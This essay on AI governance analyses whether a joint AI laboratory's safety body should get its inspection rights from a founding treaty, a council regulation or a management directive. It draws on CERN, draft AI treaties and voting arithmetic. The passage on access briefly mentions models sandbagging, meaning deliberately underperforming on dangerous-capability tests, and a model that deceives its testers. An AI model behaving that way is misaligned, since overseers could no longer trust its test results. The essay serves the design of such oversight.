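# Where to write an AI safety body's access rights: founding treaty, council regulation or management directive

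## What are a safety body's access rights, and at which legal levels can they be written?

An international AI laboratory would be a research organisation that several states found by treaty to build advanced AI together. European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in a similar way, to build machines that few of them could have paid for alone. No international AI laboratory exists as of December 2026. If states create one, it will probably have the same organs as other joint organisations. The member states would govern it through a council, which would adopt its regulations and budget. A director would head the management, hire the researchers and decide which model to train next. A safety body inside the laboratory would check whether the work is safe, and would not answer to the people who run that work.

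An access right is a safety body's legal entitlement to examine models, training runs, records, places or staff. The drafters can put that right in the founding treaty, a council regulation or a directive from the director, and the wording could be the same at all three levels. The level determines who can later remove the right and how hard that would be.

### What there is to examine

A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which together determine how it responds to what a user types. The laboratory saves copies of the weights at intervals during training, and these saved versions are called checkpoints. An inspector can study a model from outside, by sending prompts through a test interface and reading the answers, or can examine its internals. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a paper on outside auditors of AI companies, calls the first kind of access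 black-box. White-box access covers the weights, the architecture and the full activations, which are the intermediate values a model computes on its way to an answer.

A model can do well at a test interface for reasons unrelated to safety. For instance, it may deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. According to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026), white-box access has proved the most useful kind for uncovering harmful behaviours, vulnerabilities and possible sandbagging. That evidence comes from models whose weights anyone can download. As of January 2026, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on a company's closed model.

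Access to a training run, the process that produces a model's weights, means access to the code, the data and the logs, which record what happened and when. The data show what the model had a chance to learn, such as methods for making a virus more contagious. The logs might show that a team stopped a run after an odd result, changed something and started again. *Frontier AI Auditing* classes all this as "outside-the-box" access, along with documentation, the ability to retrain a model in ways the evaluator chooses, and "helpful-only" models, which are versions without the usual training to refuse dangerous requests. A safety body that reads the logs during the run can ask for a pause. If it receives them three months later, it can only report on a model that people are already using.

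A safety body also needs access to staff, because much of what it needs to know is not recorded in any file, such as which alarming result the team decided not to repeat or why a deadline moved. Access to staff means interviewing them in private and without a manager's permission, and it extends to the memos, messages and meeting notes they produce. This access is worth little if an engineer expects to lose her next contract for speaking candidly.

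Outside evaluators of AI companies get only a small part of this access. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that they rarely if ever receive training data, model internals or even basic documentation of training and deployment, although developers acknowledge that such information matters for their own confidence in their safeguards. Developers decide what to share. An internal safety body would start from a better position, since it belongs to the same organisation and works inside the same security perimeter. But if its access depends only on the director's goodwill, its legal position is much like an outside auditor's.

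### Three legal levels

The founding treaty is the agreement between states that creates the organisation and binds its organs. Governments negotiate and sign it, and in many countries parliament must approve it before the state can ratify it, which means formally agreeing to be bound. Amending the treaty normally requires agreement among the member states and often a second round of domestic approvals, though the votes and ratifications required vary considerably between organisations.

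A council regulation is a binding internal rule that the council adopts under powers the treaty gives it. The council can adopt or repeal one by vote, usually without involving a parliament. A management directive ranks below a regulation and is an internal instruction from the director to the staff, unrelated to the European Union laws of the same name. The director can issue and withdraw one on the same day. Regulations and management directives together make up the laboratory's secondary rules, meaning everything its organs adopt under the treaty.

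| Level | Who makes it | What a change takes | Who cannot undo it alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founding treaty | The member states | Agreement among states, often with new ratifications | The council, the director |
| Council regulation | The council | Another council vote | The director |
| Management directive | The director | The director's signature | The staff under the director |

An access right would read differently at each level, because each has a different job to do. In the treaty it might run:

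> The safety body shall have access at any time to any of the organisation's models, training runs, records, places and staff that the body judges relevant to its work.

In a council regulation:

> Within five working days of a written request, the director shall give the safety body the weights and checkpoints of the model it names, the code, data and logs of the run that produced that model, and private interviews with the staff who worked on it.

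And in a management directive:

> Before a training run starts, the team leader shall open read-only accounts on the training cluster for the inspectors on the attached list, and shall tell the team that they may speak to those inspectors without asking a manager.

The treaty sentence names no technology and lets the safety body judge what is relevant. The regulation adds a deadline and makes someone responsible for meeting it. Only the directive gives an inspector a working login. A laboratory with only the treaty sentence could spend its first year in disputes over practical details such as passwords, so any workable design will probably use all three levels. The difficult part is deciding which elements of the right must be in the treaty.

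A rule at a lower level may not contradict one at a higher level, because the council has only the authority that the treaty confers, and the director has only what the treaty and the council confer. If the treaty grants access to every model, the council may not adopt a regulation that exempts models for military customers, but it may add to the right, for example by letting the safety body keep its own copies of the weights. If the treaty does not mention access, no higher rule stops the council from granting it one year and removing it the next.

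Lower rules can weaken an access right even when the treaty grants it. Staff may go on following an invalid regulation until someone with authority declares it invalid, and the safety body may have nobody to ask for that ruling. Lower rules also have to fill in details that the higher ones leave open, and those details can narrow the right. In the sample sentences above, the treaty promises access "at any time" and the regulation allows five working days. A council lawyer would call the five days a practical detail, but a safety inspector who wanted to see a run that would finish sooner would call them a contradiction.

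A treaty can restrain a council, even though the same states signed the treaty and sit on the council, because the procedure for changing a treaty is more demanding. Delegates can settle a council vote among themselves in an afternoon, whereas an amendment that goes back to national capitals takes longer, involves people who were not in the meeting and gives opponents time to organise. No legal level will protect access if every member government firmly wants to end it, but a treaty helps in the more common case where some members want to end access, others do not much care, and the subject comes up late in the agenda.

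### Four questions about any access rule

If the treaty sentence is in force, the obvious threat to it is a change to its text, such as deleting "every". Its security therefore depends partly on who can amend it and how many votes they need.

Access rights can also end without a vote if the rule granting them has a sunset, a date or event at which it ends unless somebody renews it. A regulation with a five-year term lapses if the council is too deadlocked or too busy to renew it in the fifth year. A directive might lapse even less visibly, when its author leaves office and the successor never reissues it.

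Interpretive authority, the power to decide with binding effect what a text means, is a separate matter. Someone may have to decide whether a small model that the laboratory trains to imitate a large one is a "model" in its own right, or whether "member of staff" includes a researcher whom a member government lends to the laboratory and still pays. A council that answers such questions itself can narrow the right without changing the text.

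The remaining danger is the hardest to see from outside, because the text of the access right and its official meaning stay the same. The safety body may keep its right to see all records but have to read them in a room with one terminal, after waiting nine months for a security clearance. Management can also use reclassification, which means moving something into a category that the right does not cover. For example, it can call a training run an "experiment" or a model a "component" of a partner's product.

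The durability and precision of access rights need separate assessment, since a legal level can do well on one and badly on the other. A treaty article is hard to amend and need not expire, but its wording tends to be general, which leaves a lot to whoever interprets it. A management directive can be precise enough to leave no room for dispute, but the director can revoke it quickly.

### Why a council or director might later want less access

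Generous access is easy to grant at the founding, when the laboratory has no model to inspect, no failure to hide and no launch date to miss. It will have reasons to restrict access later, and some of them will be reasonable.

Speed is likely to come first. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* estimates that the more experimental white-box methods would probably need over 20 business days. A director who believes that a rival is a few weeks ahead will find that delay hard to accept. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, named superpower rivalry and companies' financial incentives as reasons it is too late to halt AI development. A joint laboratory might escape the financial incentives but would hardly escape the rivalry, particularly if its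 members founded it to keep up with a rival.

Secrecy is the most awkward motive for limiting access, because it is sometimes a good reason. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model, and each additional person who can read them is someone a spy could bribe or deceive. A council might sincerely conclude that giving ten inspectors full access is more dangerous than whatever they would find. It might also make the same argument when its real worry is something else, and the two cases look alike from outside. Member states may have their own secrets to protect, such as classified training data that one government supplied and does not want other countries' nationals to read.

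The resources that inspection uses are a less dramatic but constant reason to cut it back. The safety body's tests need chips that could be training the next model, and its work takes up the time of senior engineers, who are the staff in shortest supply. Inspection is easy to trim when budgets are tight, because the benefit of preventing a disaster doesn't show up in the accounts.

A report by inspectors that the flagship model deceives its testers would embarrass both the director who approved the run and the ministers who told their parliaments that the money was well spent. The council and the director may still have different interests, since a council that distrusts its director has good reason to protect the safety body, one of the few sources of information the director does not control. Access is in more danger when neither the council nor the director wants to know what inspectors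 would find.

### Diplomacy in autumn 2026

Researchers have drafted whole treaties on AI, but governments are much less advanced, and only one of their four main initiatives this autumn mentions access for evaluators. That September initiative, which the President of the Republic of Finland published as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), asks companies for mandatory testing before deployment and for independent evaluation, "with qualified evaluators granted sufficient access to assess risks", but does not specify who judges what is sufficient. It also asks UN member states to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as supporters on 22 September, with the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France,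 Japan and India absent. Four days later Singapore asked the UN General Assembly to explore a framework convention on AI safeguards, a broad treaty that would set principles and create institutions, and perhaps a body with some of the functions of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Garekar's account of the speech does not mention access. On 9 November nine governments, now including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, among them OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Government of the Netherlands published. It asks for common evaluation standards, incident reporting and independent oversight inside companies, but it grants evaluators no access. Developers undertake only to "support" independent evaluation "where appropriate", in line with existing practices. On 23 November UN Secretary-General António Guterres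 asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as quoted in The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) lists contents ranging from common approaches to testing to independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models, but does not mention access. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so the deadline will fall during his successor's term.

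## Where do joint laboratories and proposals for AI bodies place access today?

CERN is the closest working model for a joint AI laboratory. Its safety is checked by an internal unit, under rules the director controls, and by French and Swiss regulators, who visit under an international agreement the director cannot change. People who have designed institutions for AI have mostly copied neither arrangement. Of four detailed proposals, two write access into a treaty and two leave it for later. In one proposal from each pair, the members who might come to want less access could rewrite the treaty with the same votes they need for any other important decision.

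### CERN's internal safety unit

CERN's site straddles the border between France and Switzerland, and its accelerators make some of their own components radioactive. Goehring-Crinon explains in *The CERN Safety Policy and Organization in matters of Safety* (2017) that CERN makes its own internal rules and that national authorities need the Director-General's approval to enter the site. Joint organisations often have this kind of immunity because it stops any one member from interfering, and an AI laboratory would probably want it too. The drawback is that only CERN's own staff check its safety, unless states agree otherwise.

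That job falls mainly to the Health and Safety and Environmental Protection Unit, whose authority comes from the Director-General. Under CERN's Safety Policy, the Director-General is "ultimately responsible for Safety at CERN" and assigns the unit its monitoring role, which covers compliance with the safety rules and the handling of emergencies. The unit reports directly to the Director-General. Its detailed terms of reference are in an annex to Safety Regulation SR-SO, which sets out safety responsibilities at CERN.

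Despite its title, SR-SO looks more like a management directive than a council regulation. According to CERN's *How to establish a Safety Rule*, the safety unit drafts such rules after consulting experts and the departments concerned. The Enlarged Directorate, made up of directors and department heads, endorsed this procedure at the end of 2018, together with a Safety Policy Committee. The Director-General chooses that committee's members, as an earlier Director-General told CERN staff when appointing a new committee. The document doesn't mention a Council vote on safety rules.

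Rules at this level change when the management changes. According to CERN Bulletin's *A new era of safety at CERN*, new documents replaced the old safety policy and codes on 29 September 2014, after a series of memoranda had already partly rewritten them. A second version of SR-SO then replaced the first, and CERN told staff that it reflected changes in the management structure since the start of 2016. Neither revision looks like an attempt to weaken the safety unit, which had grown by taking in the medical service and the fire brigade. But a less friendly management could shrink the unit's terms of reference in the same way.

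This arrangement suits CERN better than it would suit an AI laboratory. The unit reports directly to the Director-General, so it sits outside the departments it monitors. The radiation protection group is also solely responsible for its field, whereas most safety duties at CERN follow the ordinary chain of management. A Director-General has little to gain from hiding a radiation problem that staff badges will record anyway. At an AI laboratory, the riskiest decisions would often be the director's own, and a unit that reports to the director would struggle to check them.

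### The French and Swiss regulators

France, Switzerland and CERN signed an agreement on radiation protection and safety on 15 November 2010. *France signs a tripartite agreement with CERN and Switzerland* (2010), from the French nuclear safety authority (ASN), describes it as a formal framework for the host countries' monitoring role that also recognises CERN's special nature as an international organisation. Until then, agreements from 1972, 1993 and 2000 had applied different rules to the French and Swiss parts of what is technically a single installation.

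Under the English draft agreement that CERN (2010) put before its Council, CERN still writes its own safety rules but submits them to the French and Swiss authorities, who certify in writing that the rules give guarantees equivalent to those of national law. The three parties meet at least twice a year. The authorities propose dates and themes for the coming year's visits, and all three agree on the programme. Extra visits are possible "if circumstances so dictate". After each visit the authorities write a letter, and CERN must respond to their observations and requests, though the agreement does not oblige it to do what they ask. CERN must also report any significant event immediately.

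These access rights would be weak for an AI safety body. Inspectors who have to agree the date and subject with management in advance are unlikely to see a training run that management would prefer to hide. The agreement also covers only facilities that use ionising radiation.

Its legal position is much stronger. The official French text, *Accord entre le Conseil fédéral suisse, le Gouvernement de la République française* (2010), allows amendments only by the procedure the parties used to adopt the agreement, so all three must consent. A party that wants to leave must give three years' notice. On CERN's side, adoption took a two-thirds vote of the Council. The Director-General therefore cannot end the visits alone, and a hostile Council majority would need three years to get out of them. Other CERN members can outvote France and Switzerland in the Council, but they cannot amend this agreement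 without both countries' consent. Only the annexes are easier to change, since the three parties can do that at their regular meetings. One annex lists the safety documents that CERN must supply, so the parties can change part of what the regulators see this way.

The agreement also helps CERN's internal safety and radiation protection unit a little. The unit represents CERN at the meetings, so it regularly addresses people whom the Director-General does not employ. But it presumably speaks there on CERN's behalf.

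Host-country inspection would be harder to arrange for AI. A French official who measures radiation at CERN learns nothing that the other members would want to keep from France, but they might not want the same official to have access to a model's weights.

### Two treaties that write access into the text

The most detailed access clauses for AI come from drafts that would restrict its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), is a complete draft agreement with commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The agreement would set up a Coalition Technical Body to monitor AI training in the member states. Its inspectors would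 enter data centres owned by others, but most of the access clauses would need little rewording to fit a safety body inside a joint laboratory.

Article IV of the agreement bans training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, slightly less than developers used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a government must report to the technical body before training starts and include all the training code and data. The body's staff get supervised, logged access to the data, and the body can refuse permission for the run if that access is insufficient. Once training starts, the body may monitor it and receives checkpoints on request, including the final model. It can order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour.

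Article X of the agreement also voids any contract term, such as a non-disclosure clause, that would stop employees from reporting violations, and it forbids retaliation against them.

The text does not specify how the monitoring of a run would work in practice. A note assigns the initial details to an unwritten annex. Scher and colleagues expect a real agreement to omit many such details, and they point to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which each country settles the specifics of inspection with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Leaving details to an annex is reasonable for something like a file format, but whether inspectors see a run live or only afterwards could also be left to an annex.

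An Executive Council, initially made up of the United States and China, would govern the technical body. It would adopt the budget and appoint the Director-General, whom the same two governments could recall. Each member could also veto the body's decisions. If the technical body found something alarming in an American training run and ordered a pause, the United States, which would have the most to lose from the pause, could veto the order on a plain reading of the draft. The check is stronger before a monitored run begins, because American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing. Scher and colleagues accept this concentration of power because they think no agreement would work without both countries.

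A draft treaty with much of the same wording accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In this version, the council cannot amend the main articles alone. Under *Article XIV*, every party must accept the change, and a single government can block one the council recommends by objecting within 90 days. The council can, however, approve by majority vote the secretariat's changes to "specific definitions and implementation methods" in seven articles, including the one on inspections. It could therefore change what a right to inspect training runs covers by redefining "training run", without amending the right itself.

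Both drafts provide for challenge inspections, in which a country must let inspectors into a suspected site within 24 hours, and both cap these at 20 a year in any one country. They differ in the votes required to approve an inspection or change the cap. *Article X* of the book's draft requires a council majority for each, so no member can veto an inspection of its own territory, but a bare majority could lower the cap from 20 to one. Scher and colleagues require consensus for each, so a single member can block a change to the cap, but the United States or China could veto every inspection at home. Under both drafts, the country being inspected must approve the team, which gives it another chance to stall.

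A high voting threshold therefore protects access only when the vote is on removing it. If inspectors need a vote each time they want to inspect something, the same threshold protects anyone with something to hide. A safety body inside a laboratory could avoid this problem if it had the right to request access on its own initiative, as the technical body can with checkpoints, and if nobody could veto the request.

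### Two laboratories that leave access for later

The other two proposals would actually build AI, which makes them closer to the laboratory in question. They contain much less about access.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) includes a plain-English draft treaty for a project led by the United States and other democracies. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the organisation through which governments jointly ran communications satellites. The treaty requires extensive testing of models but creates no internal safety body to do it. Members that want to train their own very large models must accept oversight from the project, but the treaty gives no one a similar right to inspect the project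 itself. The main internal rule would be a responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments that ties further development to safety measures. Members would agree on this policy later, by supermajority.

Forethought relies on other safeguards, mostly to stop the United States from seizing the project. The leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the technology allows, the project would also encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, two thirds of whom would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Neither measure helps much with inspection, since a government would still need someone to tell it when to use its kill switch. The encryption might hinder inspection, because a safety body could need the founders' permission to study the weights unless the treaty gave it a standing exception.

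The project would also contract development out to one or more companies, so the engineers would work for a contractor and the training logs would probably belong to it. A treaty right to see the organisation's records and staff might not cover them, so the drafters would have to repeat that right in the contract. Forethought presents the text as work in progress that is almost certainly wrong in its specifics, and the lack of a safety body may be an oversight rather than a decision.

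*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) gives oversight more attention. This blueprint, published by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, describes a European laboratory for trustworthy general-purpose AI. A board of political representatives from the member countries would govern the laboratory, and two boards of independent experts would oversee its work. The Mission Alignment Board would conduct internal audits, publish parts of them and be protected from management influence. The Scaling and Deployment Board would advise on releasing models and audit the laboratory's compliance with its safety and security framework. Its experts would work outside the Executive Director's authority, which would make them more independent than CERN's safety unit.

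These boards still fall short of a safety body with secure access. The members' board would choose the first members of both boards and approve their successors, although outgoing members of the Mission Alignment Board would propose their own replacements. The Scaling and Deployment Board would help write the safety framework and share responsibility for enforcing it, so it would partly be auditing itself. The Mission Alignment Board's audits would concentrate on strategic matters and avoid daily operations. Petropoulos and colleagues want this limit because they blame added bureaucracy for a decline in performance at DARPA, the American defence research agency. But training logs come from daily operations, so the auditors could miss the best evidence about a model.

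The blueprint's governance chapter calls for outside experts to have "sufficient visibility" into the laboratory's activities but does not list what the auditors may examine. The initiative that Finland's president published this September is about as vague, with its phrase "sufficient access". Expert boards with a duty to audit but no stated right to see anything specific would have to negotiate for access each time, probably with the people they were auditing.

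Petropoulos and colleagues also propose a Responsible Governance Plan, which would set triggers in advance for stronger oversight as AI becomes more capable. This could help a safety body gain more access without another political fight. However, the Mission Alignment Board would need approval for the plan from the members' board and, according to one passage, from the Executive Director as well. The director could then insist on triggers that would never be met.

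### When the same votes change the treaty and the rules

| Arrangement | Location of the access rule | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| CERN's safety unit | Safety Policy and SR-SO | CERN's management |
| French and Swiss visits to CERN | Agreement of 2010 | France, Switzerland and CERN together |
| Scher and colleagues | Treaty, with monitoring details in an annex | The Executive Council, by consensus |
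| Draft published with the book | Treaty | Every party for the articles, a council majority for definitions and methods |
| Forethought | None yet, though a scaling policy would follow | Two thirds of the votes for the treaty, a supermajority for the policy |
| Petropoulos and colleagues | Audit duties, with no stated level | EU institutions for the founding regulation, the members' board for the safety framework |

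If Forethought's draft treaty gave a safety body access to every model at any time, two thirds of the votes could remove that right, because the draft treats treaty amendments like other major decisions. Removing the right from the scaling policy would presumably take a similar supermajority. Placing it in the treaty instead would therefore give the safety body almost no extra protection against the members, although it would still stop the director from withdrawing the right alone.

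In the agreement by Scher and colleagues, an access right in Article IV is likewise about as easy for the Executive Council to repeal as an ordinary rule of its own. The council makes all its proactive decisions and amends the treaty by consensus. Other parties may recommend amendments but cannot vote on them.

Scher and colleagues would answer that consensus is hard to reach. They describe their agreement as resilient to short-term pressure because no restriction can be loosened unless every council member agrees, and the first two members are rivals. The rule protects inspectors' access as long as the rivals disagree about loosening it. If the United States worried about Chinese training runs, it would refuse to weaken the clause that lets inspectors see them, even if China offered to weaken it equally for both. The protection fails when both governments want less inspection, perhaps because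 each has a project it wants to keep secret. The other parties to the treaty, who would bear the consequences of an accident, could object but not stop the change.

Members of a joint laboratory are more likely than rivals under an arms-control agreement to want the same thing. They own the laboratory together, so a competitor's lead or an embarrassing finding could give them all the same reason to cut inspection short. Consensus is therefore a weaker safeguard among partners than among adversaries, and Scher and colleagues' defence does not carry over well from their agreement to a laboratory.

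Treaty status still gives access rights some protection in such a system, though it can't stop a determined council from repealing them. Scher and colleagues would have the council circulate each proposed amendment to all parties, with an explanation of its reasons and expected effects. A council that wanted to repeal the right to see checkpoints would therefore have to announce and defend the change, and this publicity can deter a council that is worried about its reputation. If the right were only an internal rule, the council might change it without telling anyone outside.

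The arrangements that give real protection require consent from someone outside the council. France and Switzerland must both agree before CERN can rewrite the visiting rules. In the book's draft, a country with no seat on the council can block an amendment to the main articles. An AI laboratory could similarly require consent from all member states' parliaments, from the host country or perhaps from the safety body itself. This would also make useful amendments harder, and anyone with a veto could demand something in return for not using it.

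### Is a treaty too slow?

Petropoulos and colleagues would avoid a treaty because they expect an intergovernmental organisation like CERN to take years to establish, which is too slow given the pace of AI development. They prefer a Joint Undertaking, a body that the European Union can create by regulation for research with public and private partners. Their main evidence is EuroHPC, the joint undertaking for European supercomputers, which they report was operational ten months after its proposal. If they are right about the delay, it is a serious objection to putting access in a treaty, because a safety body set up after the first dangerous model appears would have missed the most important part of its job.

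The ten months EuroHPC took to become operational are less impressive than they seem, because a body can be operational with very few people. In 2023, five years after it was proposed, EuroHPC had 36 staff and was having significant difficulty meeting its recruitment target, according to the European Court of Auditors' report for that year, which the blueprint cites in a footnote. Petropoulos and colleagues themselves call EuroHPC's administration a cautionary tale and attribute its problems to ambiguities about governance. A safety body needs inspectors who can read training code, and a quick legal start would do little good if most of those posts were unfilled.

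EuroHPC also did not need a new treaty, because Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union already lets the EU set up joint undertakings. Countries outside the EU can take part by associating with EU research programmes, as the United Kingdom has done to join EuroHPC. This could work for Canada or Switzerland. The United States and China seem unlikely to join a laboratory on those terms, and a laboratory that included either would probably need its own founding treaty.

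CERN's history gives some idea of how long a treaty takes. Its founding convention dates from 1 July 1953, and CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1971) records that the Council held its first session on 7 October 1954, fifteen months later. Those fifteen months exclude the negotiations before signature, which a proposal such as EuroHPC's still has ahead of it. The 2010 safety agreement is a better guide to the whole process. When CERN announced the result, it reported that talks with the French and Swiss authorities had started about 18 months earlier. The agreement entered into force ten months after it was signed, so an agreement on one subject among three parties who already worked together took well over two years.

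Secondary rules can also be slow. CERN's safety unit got a new head at the beginning of 2018, who reviewed the procedure for making safety rules, and CERN published the resulting rule on 8 February 2019. The rule did not need approval from any parliament or, apparently, a Council vote, but CERN had to consult the departments that would be bound by it. A rule about access to training runs would meet at least as much resistance from the people who conduct them. The director could issue it in a day, but only without consulting them.

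States could also make the treaty route faster. Forethought would start with a small group of founding members, because fewer governments can agree faster, and would treat the first treaty as interim. Scher and colleagues want a text ready before leaders decide to act, so that negotiators do not have to write one from scratch. Both ideas would speed up a treaty, though a directive would still be quicker.

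Above all, the speed argument is about whether to have a treaty, not where to put access once states have decided to negotiate one. If they are already arguing about voting shares and the location of data centres, a sentence on the safety body's access adds little work. It could cause a long delay if some government objects to the principle, but that government would probably object to the same sentence in a council regulation, and it is better to find out before the laboratory has trained anything. The council and the director can write the practical details while national parliaments are still considering the main text, so those details need not delay the treaty.

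Access rights can be protected even on the fast route. The EU institutions, not the laboratory's own council, adopt the regulation that creates a Joint Undertaking, and the members' board could not amend it by itself. The drafters could write the expert boards' access to models, logs and staff into that regulation, so that any change would have to go back through the EU institutions. If they left access to rules that the members' board adopts after the laboratory opens, the board could cut it at any later meeting.

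## How hard is it to change a rule at each level, and do entrenched rules last longer?

Entrenchment means making a rule harder to change than ordinary rules. A treaty right that every member must agree to amend is about as entrenched as a rule can be, because any one state can block a change, including an improvement. It is harder to establish whether entrenchment makes rights last longer in practice. Studies of American and British public agencies link some forms of legal protection to longer lives, while a large study of international organisations finds that flexible treaties neither help nor hurt survival. But all of these studies measure how long a body exists rather than how long it keeps its rights, and a safety body could exist for decades without access to training logs.

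### Votes in a council of twelve

Suppose twelve states set up an AI laboratory and each has one vote. If a change needs *q* votes out of *n*, any *n* − *q* + 1 members can block it by withholding their votes.

| Where the access right is | Votes needed to change it | Members who can block a change |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty that all must ratify to amend | 12 | 1 |
| Council regulation, two-thirds majority | 8 | 5 |
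| Council regulation, simple majority | 7 | 6 |
| Management directive | 0 | None |

Six members can block a change to a regulation that needs a simple majority, because a tie leaves the regulation as it was. Nobody outside management can block a change to a directive. If the director withdraws the safety body's access, the states that support it can restore it only by adopting a regulation, which takes seven votes. Had the right been in a majority-vote regulation from the start, six of those states could have kept it.

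The number of votes needed to change a rule can depend on how many members stay away or abstain. Under the convention that founded CERN, ordinary decisions take a simple majority of the member states "represented and voting", and a meeting is valid if a majority of the states entitled to vote attend. Seven of the twelve states could therefore hold a meeting, and four of them could repeal a regulation. More important decisions take two-thirds "of all the Member States", which is always eight votes out of twelve, so an absent delegation counts against the change.

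CERN's Council must also use the stricter formula to create a subordinate body or set its terms of reference. CERN's safety unit is not such a body, since its authority comes from the Director-General. But an AI laboratory that copied the clause could make its safety body a subordinate body of the council and write the access right into that body's terms of reference. Changing those terms would presumably take eight votes too, so five friendly states could protect the right even if the treaty had no article on access.

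How much a higher threshold helps depends on whether members decide independently. Suppose each of the twelve members has a 70 per cent chance of favouring repeal, whatever the others think. At least seven (a simple majority) will then favour it 88 per cent of the time and at least eight (two-thirds) 72 per cent of the time, but all twelve will agree only about once in seventy. On these numbers, moving from a simple majority to two-thirds adds little protection, while requiring unanimity adds a lot.

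If instead a single event, such as a rival's breakthrough, has a 70 per cent chance of turning all twelve members against inspection together, repeal succeeds 70 per cent of the time under every threshold, including unanimity. Real councils fall between the two cases. Slow ratification moves them towards the first, because twelve parliaments voting at different times will not all be reacting to the same news.

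### When the safety body needs more access

A high threshold for changing a rule protects the existing text, including its gaps. Suppose the treaty grants access to "models and training runs", and some years later the main worry is a group of AI agents that the laboratory uses to run its own experiments. The safety body asks for the agents' activity logs. Eleven of the twelve members agree, but the other member supplied the agents and regards the logs as a trade secret. If the change needs all twelve ratifications, the safety body does not get the logs. If the council could grant access by simple majority, eleven votes would be four more than it needed.

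A unanimity rule often blocks even very popular changes. If each of twelve members independently has a 90 per cent chance of supporting a change, all twelve will support it only 28 per cent of the time.

However, the council can still add to a treaty right of access by regulation. Seven votes would be enough to make these additions or to remove them later.

A regulation cannot improve access if the treaty itself contains a limit, such as a rule that inspectors must give five days' notice. Nor can it help if the improvement requires something the treaty does not let the council order, such as entry to a data centre that belongs to a member government. In either case, the safety body needs twelve ratifications again. Founders who accept a limit on access in order to get a treaty article should therefore expect the limit to last as long as the right.

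### Weighted votes in Forethought's draft

Members' votes can be weighted, as in Forethought's draft treaty for a joint AGI project, which allocates votes by equity. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the eight other founders would share 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent is reserved for countries in good standing, broadly those that do not attack members or train very large models without permission. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale in stages to companies, individuals and other countries, but only the countries would get votes.

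Ordinary decisions take a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone, and an access right in an ordinary council regulation would last only as long as the United States wanted it to. Treaty amendments take two-thirds of the vote share. If all the equity carries votes, the nine founders hold 67 per cent, a third of a percentage point more than an amendment needs. This gives the small founders some influence. They hold just under 1.9 per cent each on average, and if one of that size refuses, the other eight have 65.1 per cent and must find another 1.5 points among the non-founding members. No amendment can pass without the United States, because everyone else together holds 48 per cent.

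The result changes if companies buy the equity that is for sale. The draft does not specify whether the two-thirds is calculated from a total that includes non-voting shares. If only voting equity counts, the shares are as follows.

| Equity without votes | Voting equity | United States | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 52% | 67% |
| The 23 points for sale | 77 | 67.5% | 87% |
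| Those 23 points and the 10 reserved | 67 | 77.6% | 100% |

In the second row, the United States can amend the treaty alone, because all the other countries together have 32.5 per cent, slightly too little to block it. The United States gains this power once voting equity falls to 78 points, which would require companies or individuals to buy at least 22 of the 23 points. They would need only 12 if the reserved equity also carries no votes. That reading is plausible because the draft promises non-members a share of the profits but lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. The draft also invites companies worth more than a trillion dollars to join, so heavy corporate buying is plausible too. A safety body's access right would then depend on one government, even though it was in the treaty.

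The main text of Forethought's note guards against this by requiring major decisions to have two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, which means six of the nine. The United States would need five other founders to repeal an access right, however much equity it held, and any four founders could block the repeal. Four founders of average size would hold only about 7.5 per cent of the equity.

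The draft treaty in the appendix leaves this condition out and requires only two-thirds of the vote share. This may be a slip, since Forethought describes the stricter rule as a meaningful constraint on American power. Treaty amendments also appear only in the appendix's list of major decisions, not among the main text's examples, so anyone who turned the note into a real treaty would have to combine the two passages. Even then, the founders' condition would only make repeal harder. With 52 per cent of the votes, the United States could still block any amendment that gave the safety body more access.

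### Four real amendment clauses

The requirements for amending existing treaties range from two-thirds majorities to unanimity. The Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is among the easier to amend. Under Article XVIII, quoted in a note in the U.S. Code's *Title 22 Foreign Relations and Intercourse*, an amendment binds every member, including those that refuse it, once two-thirds of those present and voting have approved it and two-thirds of all members have accepted it.

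Amending CERN's convention requires written acceptance from all member states. The agreement on ITER, an experimental fusion reactor, is stricter. The ITER Council must recommend an amendment unanimously, and then every party must ratify it (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006). Each of the original parties (China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European nuclear community) can therefore block an amendment at either stage.

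The Rome Statute, which created the International Criminal Court, can be amended in more than one way. The court's *Final Clauses* normally require seven-eighths of the parties to ratify an amendment. Wikipedia's *States parties to the Rome Statute* listed 125 parties in May 2026, so an amendment needs 110 ratifications and 16 states can block it by not ratifying. For a list of provisions "of an exclusively institutional nature", two-thirds of the parties can adopt a change, which takes effect six months later without ratification.

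| Clause | Approval in the organisation | Acceptance by states | Blockers in a council of twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA Statute, Article XVIII | Two-thirds of those voting | Two-thirds | 5 |
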